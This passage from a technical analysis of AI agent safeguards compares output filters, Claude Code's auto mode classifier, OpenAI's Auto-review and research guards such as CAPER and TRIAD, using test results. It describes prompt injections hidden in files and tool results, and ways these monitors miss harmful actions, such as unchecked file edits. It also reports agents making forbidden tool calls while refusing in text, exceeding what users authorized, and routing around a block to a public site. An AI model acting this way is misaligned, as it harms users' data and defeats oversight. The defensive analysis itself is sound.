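| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 19% |

The probe helped three models a lot but Sonnet 5, which was already the most resistant, only a little. Perhaps the few attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 were also hard for the probe to recognize, which would be another case of two defenses missing the same attacks. This difference between models means that a probe's benefit with one doesn't reliably predict its benefit with another.

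The probe itself has improved too. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The company's old safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while new ones reduced it to 1.4%.

In the coding test of Fable 5.1, all the successful attacks worked on the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a separate filter flags a request that might help with cyberattacks. This happened to about 64% of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter may have sent the most dangerous material to Opus 4.8, so the two models did not necessarily face equally hard attacks. On a different set of 1,804 known attacks, the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. But the coding result suggests that a filter for one kind of harm can expose the agent to another. Anthropic says it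 is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Judging an answer with its request

An output filter often can't judge an answer without seeing the request. Suppose the recruiting agent replies with a list of names. The list is routine if the recruiter asked who has passed the accounting exam, but discriminatory if the recruiter asked which applicants are likely to become pregnant. This weakness led Anthropic to replace its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange.

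An agent's filter often also needs to know who will read the result, because that may not be the person who made the request. A table of applicants' home addresses can go to the company's personnel office but not to another applicant. Similarly, before code leaves the user's computer, Claude Code's action check finds out whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because, as Anthropic notes, the same upload can be routine or a leak.

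### Checking text as it streams

Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, which leaves a filter little time. A filter that waits for the end can judge the complete reply, but at 50 tokens a second, the user looks at an empty screen for 12 seconds before a 600-token reply appears.

A common compromise is to hold back the most recent stretch of text while the filter checks it. With a buffer of 25 tokens, the reader is half a second behind the model. But if the filter needs 60 tokens of a harmful passage to recognize it, the first 35 will already be on the screen. A larger buffer would hide more of the passage but make the reply feel slower.

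Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that classifies each token as the main model produces it. Such a filter has to judge unfinished sentences, so it can flag text that starts out alarming but turns out to be harmless. Waiting for several high scores in a row reduces these false alarms but also delays stopping harmful text.

Agents avoid much of this difficulty when they write through tools. The recruiting agent's letter is part of a tool call, and the host program can't send it until the agent has written the whole call. A filter can read the complete letter before it is sent, and nobody is watching the words appear.

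### Personal data and secrets

Developers can catch some private data with fixed patterns. Payment card numbers, for instance, end in a check digit calculated from the other digits. If a shop uses random 16-digit order numbers, a filter that flags every 16-digit number would flag all of them by mistake, while one that also tests the check digit would flag about one in ten. Passwords have no fixed format, but the program hosting the agent can compare outgoing text with the passwords it stores.

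Detecting names takes a model that reads the surrounding words, because a pattern might mistake "May" for a month in "Grace May will start in June". The recruiting agent's filter also has to tell one person's name from another's, since a letter to Grace May should contain her name but no one else's. Redacting every name would ruin the letter, but if the filter redacted none, it could let through a sentence comparing her with another applicant.

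Redaction works better if each person gets a consistent label. An agent can compare two applicants called "Applicant 1" and "Applicant 2", but it will mix them up if both are replaced with "name removed". The host program can keep the real names separately and restore them in the final letter. The remaining details can still identify someone. Every colleague would know who "the only woman on the firm's audit team" was, even though the phrase contains no name, number or address.

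### Harmless text that filters stop

A false positive on text can lead to a weaker answer instead of a refusal. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter flags a task, a less capable model answers it. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users of the earlier Fable 5 complained that the model had become less capable, until an outside test showed that a classifier was passing Fable 5's hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

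Comparing Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures this drawback directly, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, paddo reports a gap of 5.1 points between the two, which Anthropic attributed to cybersecurity safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The model's own caution is unlikely to explain the gap, because in a separate test without the extra safeguards, Anthropic found that the model helped with 98.4% of permitted security requests, such as checking a website for weaknesses.

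This figure seems far higher than the 0.05% refusal rate on real traffic that Anthropic reported for its newer Constitutional Classifiers, but the two figures measure different things. Those classifiers guard against help with weapons, which few users mention, whereas ordinary programming shares commands and vocabulary with cyberattacks. A low average across all traffic can therefore hide frequent refusals for people in one occupation.

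Anthropic sometimes accepts more false positives. With Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it temporarily used a wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards while it worked on reducing the classifiers' false positive rate.

### Languages, dialects and identity groups

An overall error rate can also hide poor results in particular languages. Suppose 95% of a company's messages are in English, where the filter misses 5% of harmful text, and the other 5% are in languages where it misses 30%. If harmful text is equally common in every language, the overall miss rate is 6.25%, close to the rate for English alone.

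Most guard models are trained on far more English than any other language. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *PolyGuard* that focusing on a few languages, such as English and Chinese, has held back multilingual moderation. They assembled 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages, and the resulting guard outperformed earlier open and commercial ones by 5.5%. Those 17 languages still exclude most of the languages people speak. Developers also can't infer a guard's error rate in a language from a product page that lists it as supported, so they need labeled examples from each language the agent will encounter.

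Filters can make more mistakes on one dialect of a language than on another. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive as they were other tweets. Part of the problem came from the people who labeled the data. They were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. The study predates guard models built on large language models, but these models also learn from labels and can inherit the same mistake.

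Filters can wrongly flag text about identity groups and also miss hate speech against them. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged people who were arguing against hate or reclaiming a slur, along with other content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. They also missed hate speech expressed indirectly.

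Such errors would make the recruiting agent's filter itself a source of unfair treatment. If the filter held back résumés that mention a gay rights group or a Muslim charity, those applicants would wait longer for an answer or drop out of the process, even if the agent scored everyone by the same standard.

### Meaning that depends on the conversation

Some text is harmful only because of what came before it. A daily calorie figure is ordinary dietary information, but Anthropic instructs its chatbot to avoid precise diet numbers when a conversation shows signs of an eating disorder. A filter that checks only the reply would let such a number through.

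Text in a harmless setting can also do harm outside it. Anthropic's testers asked the model for a scene in a novel in which someone makes a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the caller's script, because the script would also work on real voters. A filter would miss such a script if it gave too much weight to the word "novel", and would block a lot of crime fiction if it ignored the setting.

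Harm can also build up over several messages. Suppose a recruiter asks the agent to sort applicants by graduation year, then to keep everyone who graduated after 2010, and then to draft rejections for the rest. Each request is normal office work, and none mentions age. But by following all three, the agent drafts rejections for most older applicants, including people with more relevant experience.

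Models themselves do worse in long conversations. In tests on election topics without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single harmful requests but appropriately in only 90% of conversations with several turns. The two tests used different cases and scoring, so these rates are only roughly comparable. In one conversation, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining, but in its refusals it described how someone could compile such a list.

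One remedy is to give the filter the whole conversation, which many current classifiers accept, but this takes more computation. If a conversation has 20 messages of 200 tokens each, a filter that reads each message once processes 4,000 tokens, while one that rereads the whole conversation after each message processes 42,000, unless it can reuse its earlier work. A longer text also contains more words that could set off a false alarm, and the filter is more likely to miss the one sentence that changes the meaning of the rest.

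A filter that reads everything in one conversation still misses what happens in another. The recruiter could sort the applicants on Monday and send the rejections on Thursday in a new session, with only a saved list connecting the two. On Thursday the filter would read a list of names and a proper request to write to them, but not the graduation years.

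## Checking an action before it runs

An agent can make a harmful tool call while writing a harmless reply. The recruiting agent might send letters that the recruiter wanted only as drafts, then reply, "The letters are ready for you to look over." A filter that reads only the reply finds nothing harmful in it, but an action check examines the email tool call and its recipients before the letters are sent.

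### When the text and the action disagree

Sometimes an agent refuses a request it has just carried out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including employment, and asked them for off-limits data. In about 4,500 runs, the standing instructions told the agent to make sure an action was authorized before calling a tool. In 219 of those runs, the agent made a forbidden call anyway and then declined the request in its final message. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, and in 211 of them it also made a forbidden call. Some of its messages blanked out personal details that its tool calls contained in full.

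These counts may include agents that opened a record, recognized the problem and then refused, because the test treated almost any call to a sensitive data tool as forbidden.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, found only one such contradiction in 1,600 runs without a filter. The agents still made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of those runs, nearly always without refusing in text. The researchers gave four models the same 400 tasks, which involved payments, health records, email, files and system administration, and compared four arrangements. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an unsafe tool call went ahead:

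| Arrangement | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Check on the agent's text | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Check on the tool call | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Check on the tool call, then repair of the plan | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

Checking the text and checking the call differ by 0.4 points, or about six runs in 1,600, and repairing the plan adds a further 0.6 points. Both differences could easily be chance. The experiment is fair evidence that a filter helps, but weak evidence that checking the call works better than checking the text.

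Which check worked better also depended on the model. Claude usually made no tool call when it refused in text, so checking its text worked unusually well. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, checking the tool call worked better.

None of the arrangements stopped most of the unsafe actions. In system administration, the unsafe rate fell only from 21.5% to 16.5% even with both the check and the repair. An action check can process the whole call and still fail to detect the harm.

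### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. Suppose a programmer at the recruiting company asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the application form and "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in the code project. In Anthropic's current design, the agent's tool calls go through these steps:

1. Claude Code first applies any rules that the programmer or the company has written. A rule that allows the project's test command lets the tests run immediately, and a rule that denies a command blocks it. Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one for every Python command, because a Python command can do almost anything.
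2. Claude Code then exempts actions that only read information, along with most edits inside the project. The agent's fix to the form therefore goes through unchecked. The programmer can inspect it and undo it later with version control.
3. The agent now proposes to delete 30 branches from the company's shared server. This call goes to the classifier, which first answers with a single token: yes to block or no to allow. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
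4. If the answer is yes, the classifier reads the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Here it blocks the deletion, because the request was vague and the programmer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.
5. The agent learns that the classifier blocked the call, and can try something safer, such as listing the branches and asking which ones to delete.

The example follows a real incident at Anthropic, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server.

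The exemptions save time but leave gaps. A narrow rule for a test command can still let a harmful argument through, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, although this adds delay. An edit to a project file can also be harmful, though often only once something runs or publishes the file. The classifier can still catch the harmful edit at that point. For example, it blocks the agent from committing a change that would send passwords elsewhere during an automatic build.

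The policy requires the classifier to judge an action by its effects, not by how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges the contents of the script. If the agent joins several commands together, the classifier treats them as one action.

The user can lift some blocks by giving permission, but not others. Anthropic's auto mode has a hard block on sending private data outside the company, which the user can't lift from within that mode. A specific instruction lifts most other blocks. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorize overwriting a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does, because force-pushing means overwriting that history.

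Users can also tighten the policy in conversation. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks any attempt to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds such restrictions by rereading the conversation, so a restriction is lost if Claude Code removes the message when condensing a long conversation to save space. A written deny rule avoids this problem.

### What the classifier does not read

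The classifier reads the user's messages, CLAUDE.md (a file of standing instructions for the agent) and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls from the classifier's input.

It removes the explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved the deletion. It removes the tool results because they may contain a prompt injection. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never reads the file, but it can still block the upload because the user didn't ask for one.

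When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls as input, the classifier missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

The main drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the user types "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4171, the agent may have looked the number up or guessed it. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

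Anthropic partly remedies this by having the host program supply some facts directly. Before a command that might discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the answer to the classifier, so the agent cannot add its own interpretation.

CLAUDE.md is a weak point in this separation because the agent and the classifier both read it, so a mistaken or malicious line in the file could influence both. Anthropic does ignore classifier settings in a project's own settings files, since otherwise anyone able to edit the project could add exceptions to the policy.

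### What the second stage gains and loses

The error rates given earlier for auto mode cover both stages together. Anthropic's March 2026 figures also show how the fast stage does alone:

| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 tested) | Real overeager actions missed (52 tested) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 tested) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast stage, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

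Of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast stage passes 9,150 and flags 850 (8.5%). The reasoning stage runs only on the flagged calls, clearing 810 and blocking the other 40. If a reasoned verdict takes 20 times as much compute as a one-token verdict, the two stages use an average of 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units of compute per harmless call, compared with 20 for reasoning about every call.

The second stage can clear an action that the first stage flagged but can't catch one that it passed, so adding the second stage can only increase the number of misses. It cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage flagged and about 11% of the overeager ones.

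Whether that is a good trade depends on how common and how harmful overeager actions are. If 10 of 10,000 calls are overeager, the second stage prevents about 810 wrong blocks and adds about one miss. That is worthwhile unless a miss is nearly 800 times as bad as a wrong block, and deleting a production database could easily be that bad. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

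The 17% is also very uncertain, because it represents nine misses in 52 cases. Its standard error is

√(0.173 × 0.827 / 52) = 0.052

or 5.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points either way. The interval given earlier, 9% to 30%, comes from a method better suited to small samples. Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 610 cases.

The 6.6% may be an average over repeated runs, since three misses in 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Either way, the evidence for how many overeager actions the second stage lets through consists of only five or six cases.

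The interval also doesn't account for possible bias in how Anthropic collected the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward. Overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. It treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push. In other cases it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

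### Results since March

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project and clearer rules on handling data. Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

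The miss rate across shared and unshared attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%. The unshared attacks are the better test because Anthropic could adjust the classifier to the shared ones. If the old version also missed 12% of the unshared attacks, the new one would miss about 6% + 0.02 × 88%, or just under 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks.

The miss rate depends heavily on which harmful actions the testers choose, so the fall to 7% doesn't mean that the 17% miss rate has improved by the same amount. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, whereas the 52 earlier cases came from agents trying to help. In another Anthropic study, which also tested people, auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands.

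Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. The difference favors auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The percentages also depend on a language model's grading and apply only to flagged sessions.

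### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's Auto-review checks fewer actions than auto mode because its reviewer agent reviews only requests to leave Codex's sandbox, such as to edit a file outside it or reach a blocked website.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

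This design makes the sandbox's limits very important. If Codex has permission to change files in a project, it can delete unsaved work there without review, whereas Claude Code would send such a deletion to its classifier. The default Codex sandbox does block network access, so a command inside it can't upload the same files without approval. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) adds a list of permitted websites, blocks a public text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

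The reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's classifier. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, though not its hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, so it could check where job number 4171 came from. But it may read the same deceptive material that misled the main agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but don't say whether tool results were responsible.

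In evaluations, Auto-review approved 99.1% of sampled requests that OpenAI's users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletions, were included. The researchers considered most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block.

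These results can't show whether Auto-review is better than auto mode, partly because the ranking depends on the denominator. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the approved requests, about twice auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate. But it denied only seven of the 10,000 actions in the breakdown, or 0.07%, about a sixth of auto mode's rate. Some of the denials may also have been correct, since users sometimes approve dangerous requests without understanding them.

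The miss rates don't show which reviewer is better either. Auto-review missed 9.7% of its synthetic overeager actions and auto mode missed 17% of its real ones, but the two companies used different cases and different definitions of what a filter should stop. A fair ranking would need to use the same tasks and labels for both, and count harmful actions that never reached either reviewer. Trajectory Labs used the same scenarios for both products, but it tested only prompt injection.

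### After a block

A block shouldn't end the session, because a long session will probably include at least one mistaken block. If an agent makes 200 harmless calls that reach the classifier, and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrong block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Both companies therefore return the denial to the agent and let it continue.

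Codex receives the reviewer's explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. It must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Claude Code gives its agent a similar instruction, but in most sessions the only reason the agent now receives is the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

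Both products also limit repeated attempts. Auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, harmless work would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 classified calls, compared with about 235 with the fast stage alone. Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

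These limits work less well when nobody is available to answer. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached the limit. It now lets the run continue but still blocks the action. The agent can then finish other parts of the job, but it can also keep looking for a way around the block.

Users can override a denial in many cases. In Codex, the override covers one retry of exactly the same action, and the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users approve that kind of action.

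Blocking alone may do little to change what an agent attempts. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in attempts at forbidden tool calls when their filter blocked them, though their test could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. Giving the agent useful feedback might work better. In RAIL Guard's plan repairs, none of 31 revisions led to a different unsafe call, but with so few revisions the true rate could be as high as about 11%.

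ToolSafe is a research system built around such feedback. Its guard model explains whether the user's request is harmful and whether the proposed action seems to come from an injection. The agent reads this and plans again. Mou and colleagues compared this with ending the task, using GPT-4o as the agent under prompt injection:

| Response to an unsafe step | Attacker's task completed | User's task completed |
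|---|---:|---:|
| No filter | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return feedback and continue | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks and let the agent complete twice as many of the users' tasks. In a test with a smaller agent, attacks succeeded 86.5% of the time without a filter, 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full explanation. Claude Code's rule names give more detail than a rating but less than a full explanation, so fuller reasons might help its agent recover more often.

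Later researchers tried to separate entirely harmful requests from good requests with something harmful mixed in. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard to choose among three responses: proceed, refuse or update. An update specifies which part of the plan the agent should drop and which part of the user's task it should keep. Across four agents, their system, TRIAD, reduced the average success rate of injections from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised completion of users' tasks from 28.5% to 68.6%.

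Sun and colleagues also tested ToolSafe, with much worse results than Mou and colleagues had reported. When injections were hidden in tool results, an agent using the Qwen3-32B model completed 16.0% of users' tasks with ToolSafe and 61.6% with TRIAD. Attacks succeeded 10.2% of the time with ToolSafe and 6.1% with TRIAD. Sun and colleagues had adapted the test and trained their guard, TRIAD, for this kind of case, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the results suggest that feedback that helps one agent may not help another.

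An agent that resists most attacks can also be useless. When Sun and colleagues put ToolSafe's guard model into their own system, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, but the agent completed only 0.6% of users' tasks because it refused nearly everything.

Repairing a plan takes extra time because the agent has to write a new one and the guard has to check it. In TRIAD, about 93% of updates needed one revision and another 4% needed two. The rest reached the limit of three attempts, and the system ended those tasks without running the disputed action.

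## Harmful actions the checks miss

An action check can miss a harmful action for four main reasons. The action may never reach the check, or the command's text may not show what the command will do. The check may also wrongly conclude that the user gave permission. Finally, the harm may come from several steps that each look acceptable.

### Actions that never reach the check

An agent can often get the same result in several ways, and a filter may cover only some of them. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in Claude Code's auto mode. In April 2026 they gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket. The simulated system contained other, similar jobs that the agent was supposed to leave alone. Other requests involved deleting old code branches, deleting stored files and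 restarting services.

The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized:

| Route | Harmful actions | Missed | Miss rate | Harmless actions | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File edits, exempt from the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
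| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

The exempt edits made up 36.8% of all actions. In the simulation, files inside the project held the lists of jobs and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the list instead, and auto mode doesn't send such edits to its classifier.

Sending the 51 harmful edits to the classifier would have helped only a little. At a miss rate of 70.3%, it would have caught about 15 of them, leaving about 100 misses instead of 115. Most of the misses were actions the classifier checked and allowed.

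How much the exemption matters also depends on the project. On a real computing cluster, a server keeps track of the jobs, so editing a local file wouldn't cancel any. But some companies keep the settings for their servers and data pipelines in project files, and another program may act on edits to those files automatically.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the two tests used very different cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which an agent went too far by accident. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side to make the boundary hard to find. The false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic's 10,000 harmless calls were everyday traffic, while the 69 in Ji and colleagues' test were all changes close to the limit of what the user had permitted. The agent also retried some blocked commands, and each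 retry counted as another false positive.

Labeling errors can't explain the high miss rate. A language model labeled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%. Auto mode also barely raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 29.7% without a filter to 32.8%, a gain of about four tasks.

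Since April, Anthropic has moved the classifier to a newer default model and added many rules, according to the September 2026 version of its *Choose a permission mode*. One rule blocks changes to a shared cluster that affect more than the resource the user named. Another blocks the deletion of databases and similar resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. These rules cover some of the situations in the test, so the classifier's 70.3% miss rate may well have fallen.

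File edits are still exempt, except edits to protected files such as Git's internal records and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. A file of cluster jobs isn't on the protected list, but a company that keeps one in its project can write a rule that makes Claude Code ask before editing it.

Other systems have similar gaps. Toyoda and colleagues analyzed 15 paths by which an agent can act and compared eight ways of placing a check. A gateway inspects traffic between the agent and its tools. In its simplest form, it reliably covers only one path, calls to tools over the web. The gateway covers three if the company also routes local tool connections through it. A check inside the program that hosts the agent covers more, but misses what a background process does after the tool call that started it has ended.

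A check in the operating system's kernel covers nearly every path but gives a filter much less information about what an action means. For example, it could record that the recruiting agent connected to a mail server, but not what the letter said.

Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file-editing tools as a path that escapes every check outside the kernel. That claim seems too strong, since Claude Code already sends edits of protected files to its classifier. Anthropic could send the other edits there too, without moving the check into the kernel.

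### Effects that the command doesn't show

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to delete the files left over from an earlier build and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The make tool looks up "clean" in the project's Makefile and runs whatever commands it finds there.

Depending on the project, the same commands can delete either a folder of build products that the next step recreates or the source code and its history. A filter that reads only the request and the commands receives the same input in both cases, so if it gives the same verdict, it is wrong in one of them.

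Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, use this example to introduce CAPER, a system that runs a command before judging it. Auto mode's policy of judging a script by its contents doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier sees scripts the agent writes during the session but not files that were already in the project.

CAPER handles the command in five steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment where the agent works.
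2. It runs the command there with the network turned off, records what happens, and holds back the output.
3. It reduces the record to a short report of changed files, secrets read, attempted connections and printed text.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

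For the destructive version of `make clean`, the report would list the deleted source files.

To find out whether filters recognize harm or simply block suspicious commands, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each one a safe twin. The twin had the same request, command and files, except that the code of the tool was harmless. In the dangerous version, the tool also deleted or overwrote a file that it should have left alone. The researchers also used SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with a wider range of harms, such as leaked passwords and weakened security settings. They compared CAPER with six existing systems:

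| System | Hidden harm: tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked | SABER: tasks ending in harm | SABER: tasks completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 71.6% | – | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| CARE, fixed rules with a language model for doubtful cases | 69.6% | 2.0% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| ToolSafe's guard model | 94.1% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 44.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 15.7% | 18.6% | 53.1% |
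| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 0% | 16.0% | 52.1% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes afterward | 35.3% | – | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 48.6% |

The filters that read only text could hardly distinguish the dangerous tasks from their safe twins. ToolSafe's guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 8.8% of the twins. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing in either set, so its perfect record on the safe twins means little.

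The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, since both used the same agent and the same judging model. CAPER reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The hidden-harm tasks favor CAPER because every one involves a damaged file, which CAPER's report shows directly, so SABER is probably a better guide to the gain on varied work. Neither test measures auto mode as Anthropic supplies it, because the researchers used an OpenAI model as its classifier.

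Running the command first mainly reduced false positives. When the judging model had only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins. Asking the model to predict the command's effects lowered harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked 63 twins. When the model was given the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and it blocked only one twin. Prediction and observation differed by four harmful tasks, which could be chance. An organization that can tolerate many unnecessary stops might therefore prevent much of this harm without running the command first.

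The judging model also has to understand what it is shown. With a weaker model, the effects report cut the share of harmless twin tasks that were blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Letting the agent judge its own changes works less well. YoloFS shows the agent a summary after each command so it can undo mistakes. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, yet more than a third of the tasks still ended in harm.

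CAPER adds little delay. A typical approval takes about three seconds, roughly as long as with the same model without the report, and the sandbox adds about half a second for an allowed command. The larger drawback is unfinished work. On SABER, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 57.4% without a filter to 48.6% with CAPER, while the share in which the agent declined or stopped to ask rose from 9.1% to 19.1%.

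### Misread authorization

Even a filter that identifies exactly what an action does can be wrong about whether the user permitted it. This was the most common cause of the misses Anthropic examined. The 64 harmful actions that auto mode's classifier allowed in the April test also went beyond what the user had permitted.

A request to cancel "my stale job" for a ticket authorizes the agent to cancel one job. In the test, another job for the same ticket had a name that differed by a single letter. The classifier couldn't check which job belonged to the user because Claude Code removes tool results from the classifier's input.

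Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacted more to the apparent size of an action than to its target. Auto mode as a whole missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because both rates include the exempt file edits, the mix of tasks explains part of the difference, and the pattern didn't hold within job cancellation. Auto mode also missed fewer harmful actions when the targets were in a high-impact system than in a low-impact one (74.7% against 88.1%, again counting the exempt edits), but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. It blocked more actions in high-impact systems but wasn't much better at telling the right target from the wrong one.

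Other guardrails have the same difficulty. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested reviewers on 40 scenarios with four related cases each. In one scenario, reviewers had to distinguish permission for care from permission for research. The best reviewer got all four cases right in 34 scenarios, a direct review did so in 22, and the worst reviewer in none. An answer also had to be usable to count, so badly formed output may partly explain the zero. The researchers wrote the scenarios, so a company can't use these scores to predict how often its own filter will fail.

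Giving the judge more context doesn't always help. In CAPER, 1.0% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm when the judging model was given only the command and its effects, compared with 7.8% when it was also given the whole conversation. Anthropic found something similar when it added the agent's messages and tool results to its classifier's input. But the damage in CAPER's tasks was never part of the request, so the judge could do well without reading the request. If a user wants to delete the source code, only the conversation shows that the deletion is allowed.

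### Steps that each look acceptable

Suppose an agent may spend up to 100 units from an account and has already spent 60. A filter that compares only the next payment with the limit would allow a payment of 70, which would bring the total to 130.

The recruiting agent could leak data in a similar way. It might copy applicants' files into a project folder so a hiring manager can find them. Later, the recruiter might ask the agent to share the folder with an outside agency that needs the job description. Each step serves a reasonable request, but together they give the agency every applicant's file.

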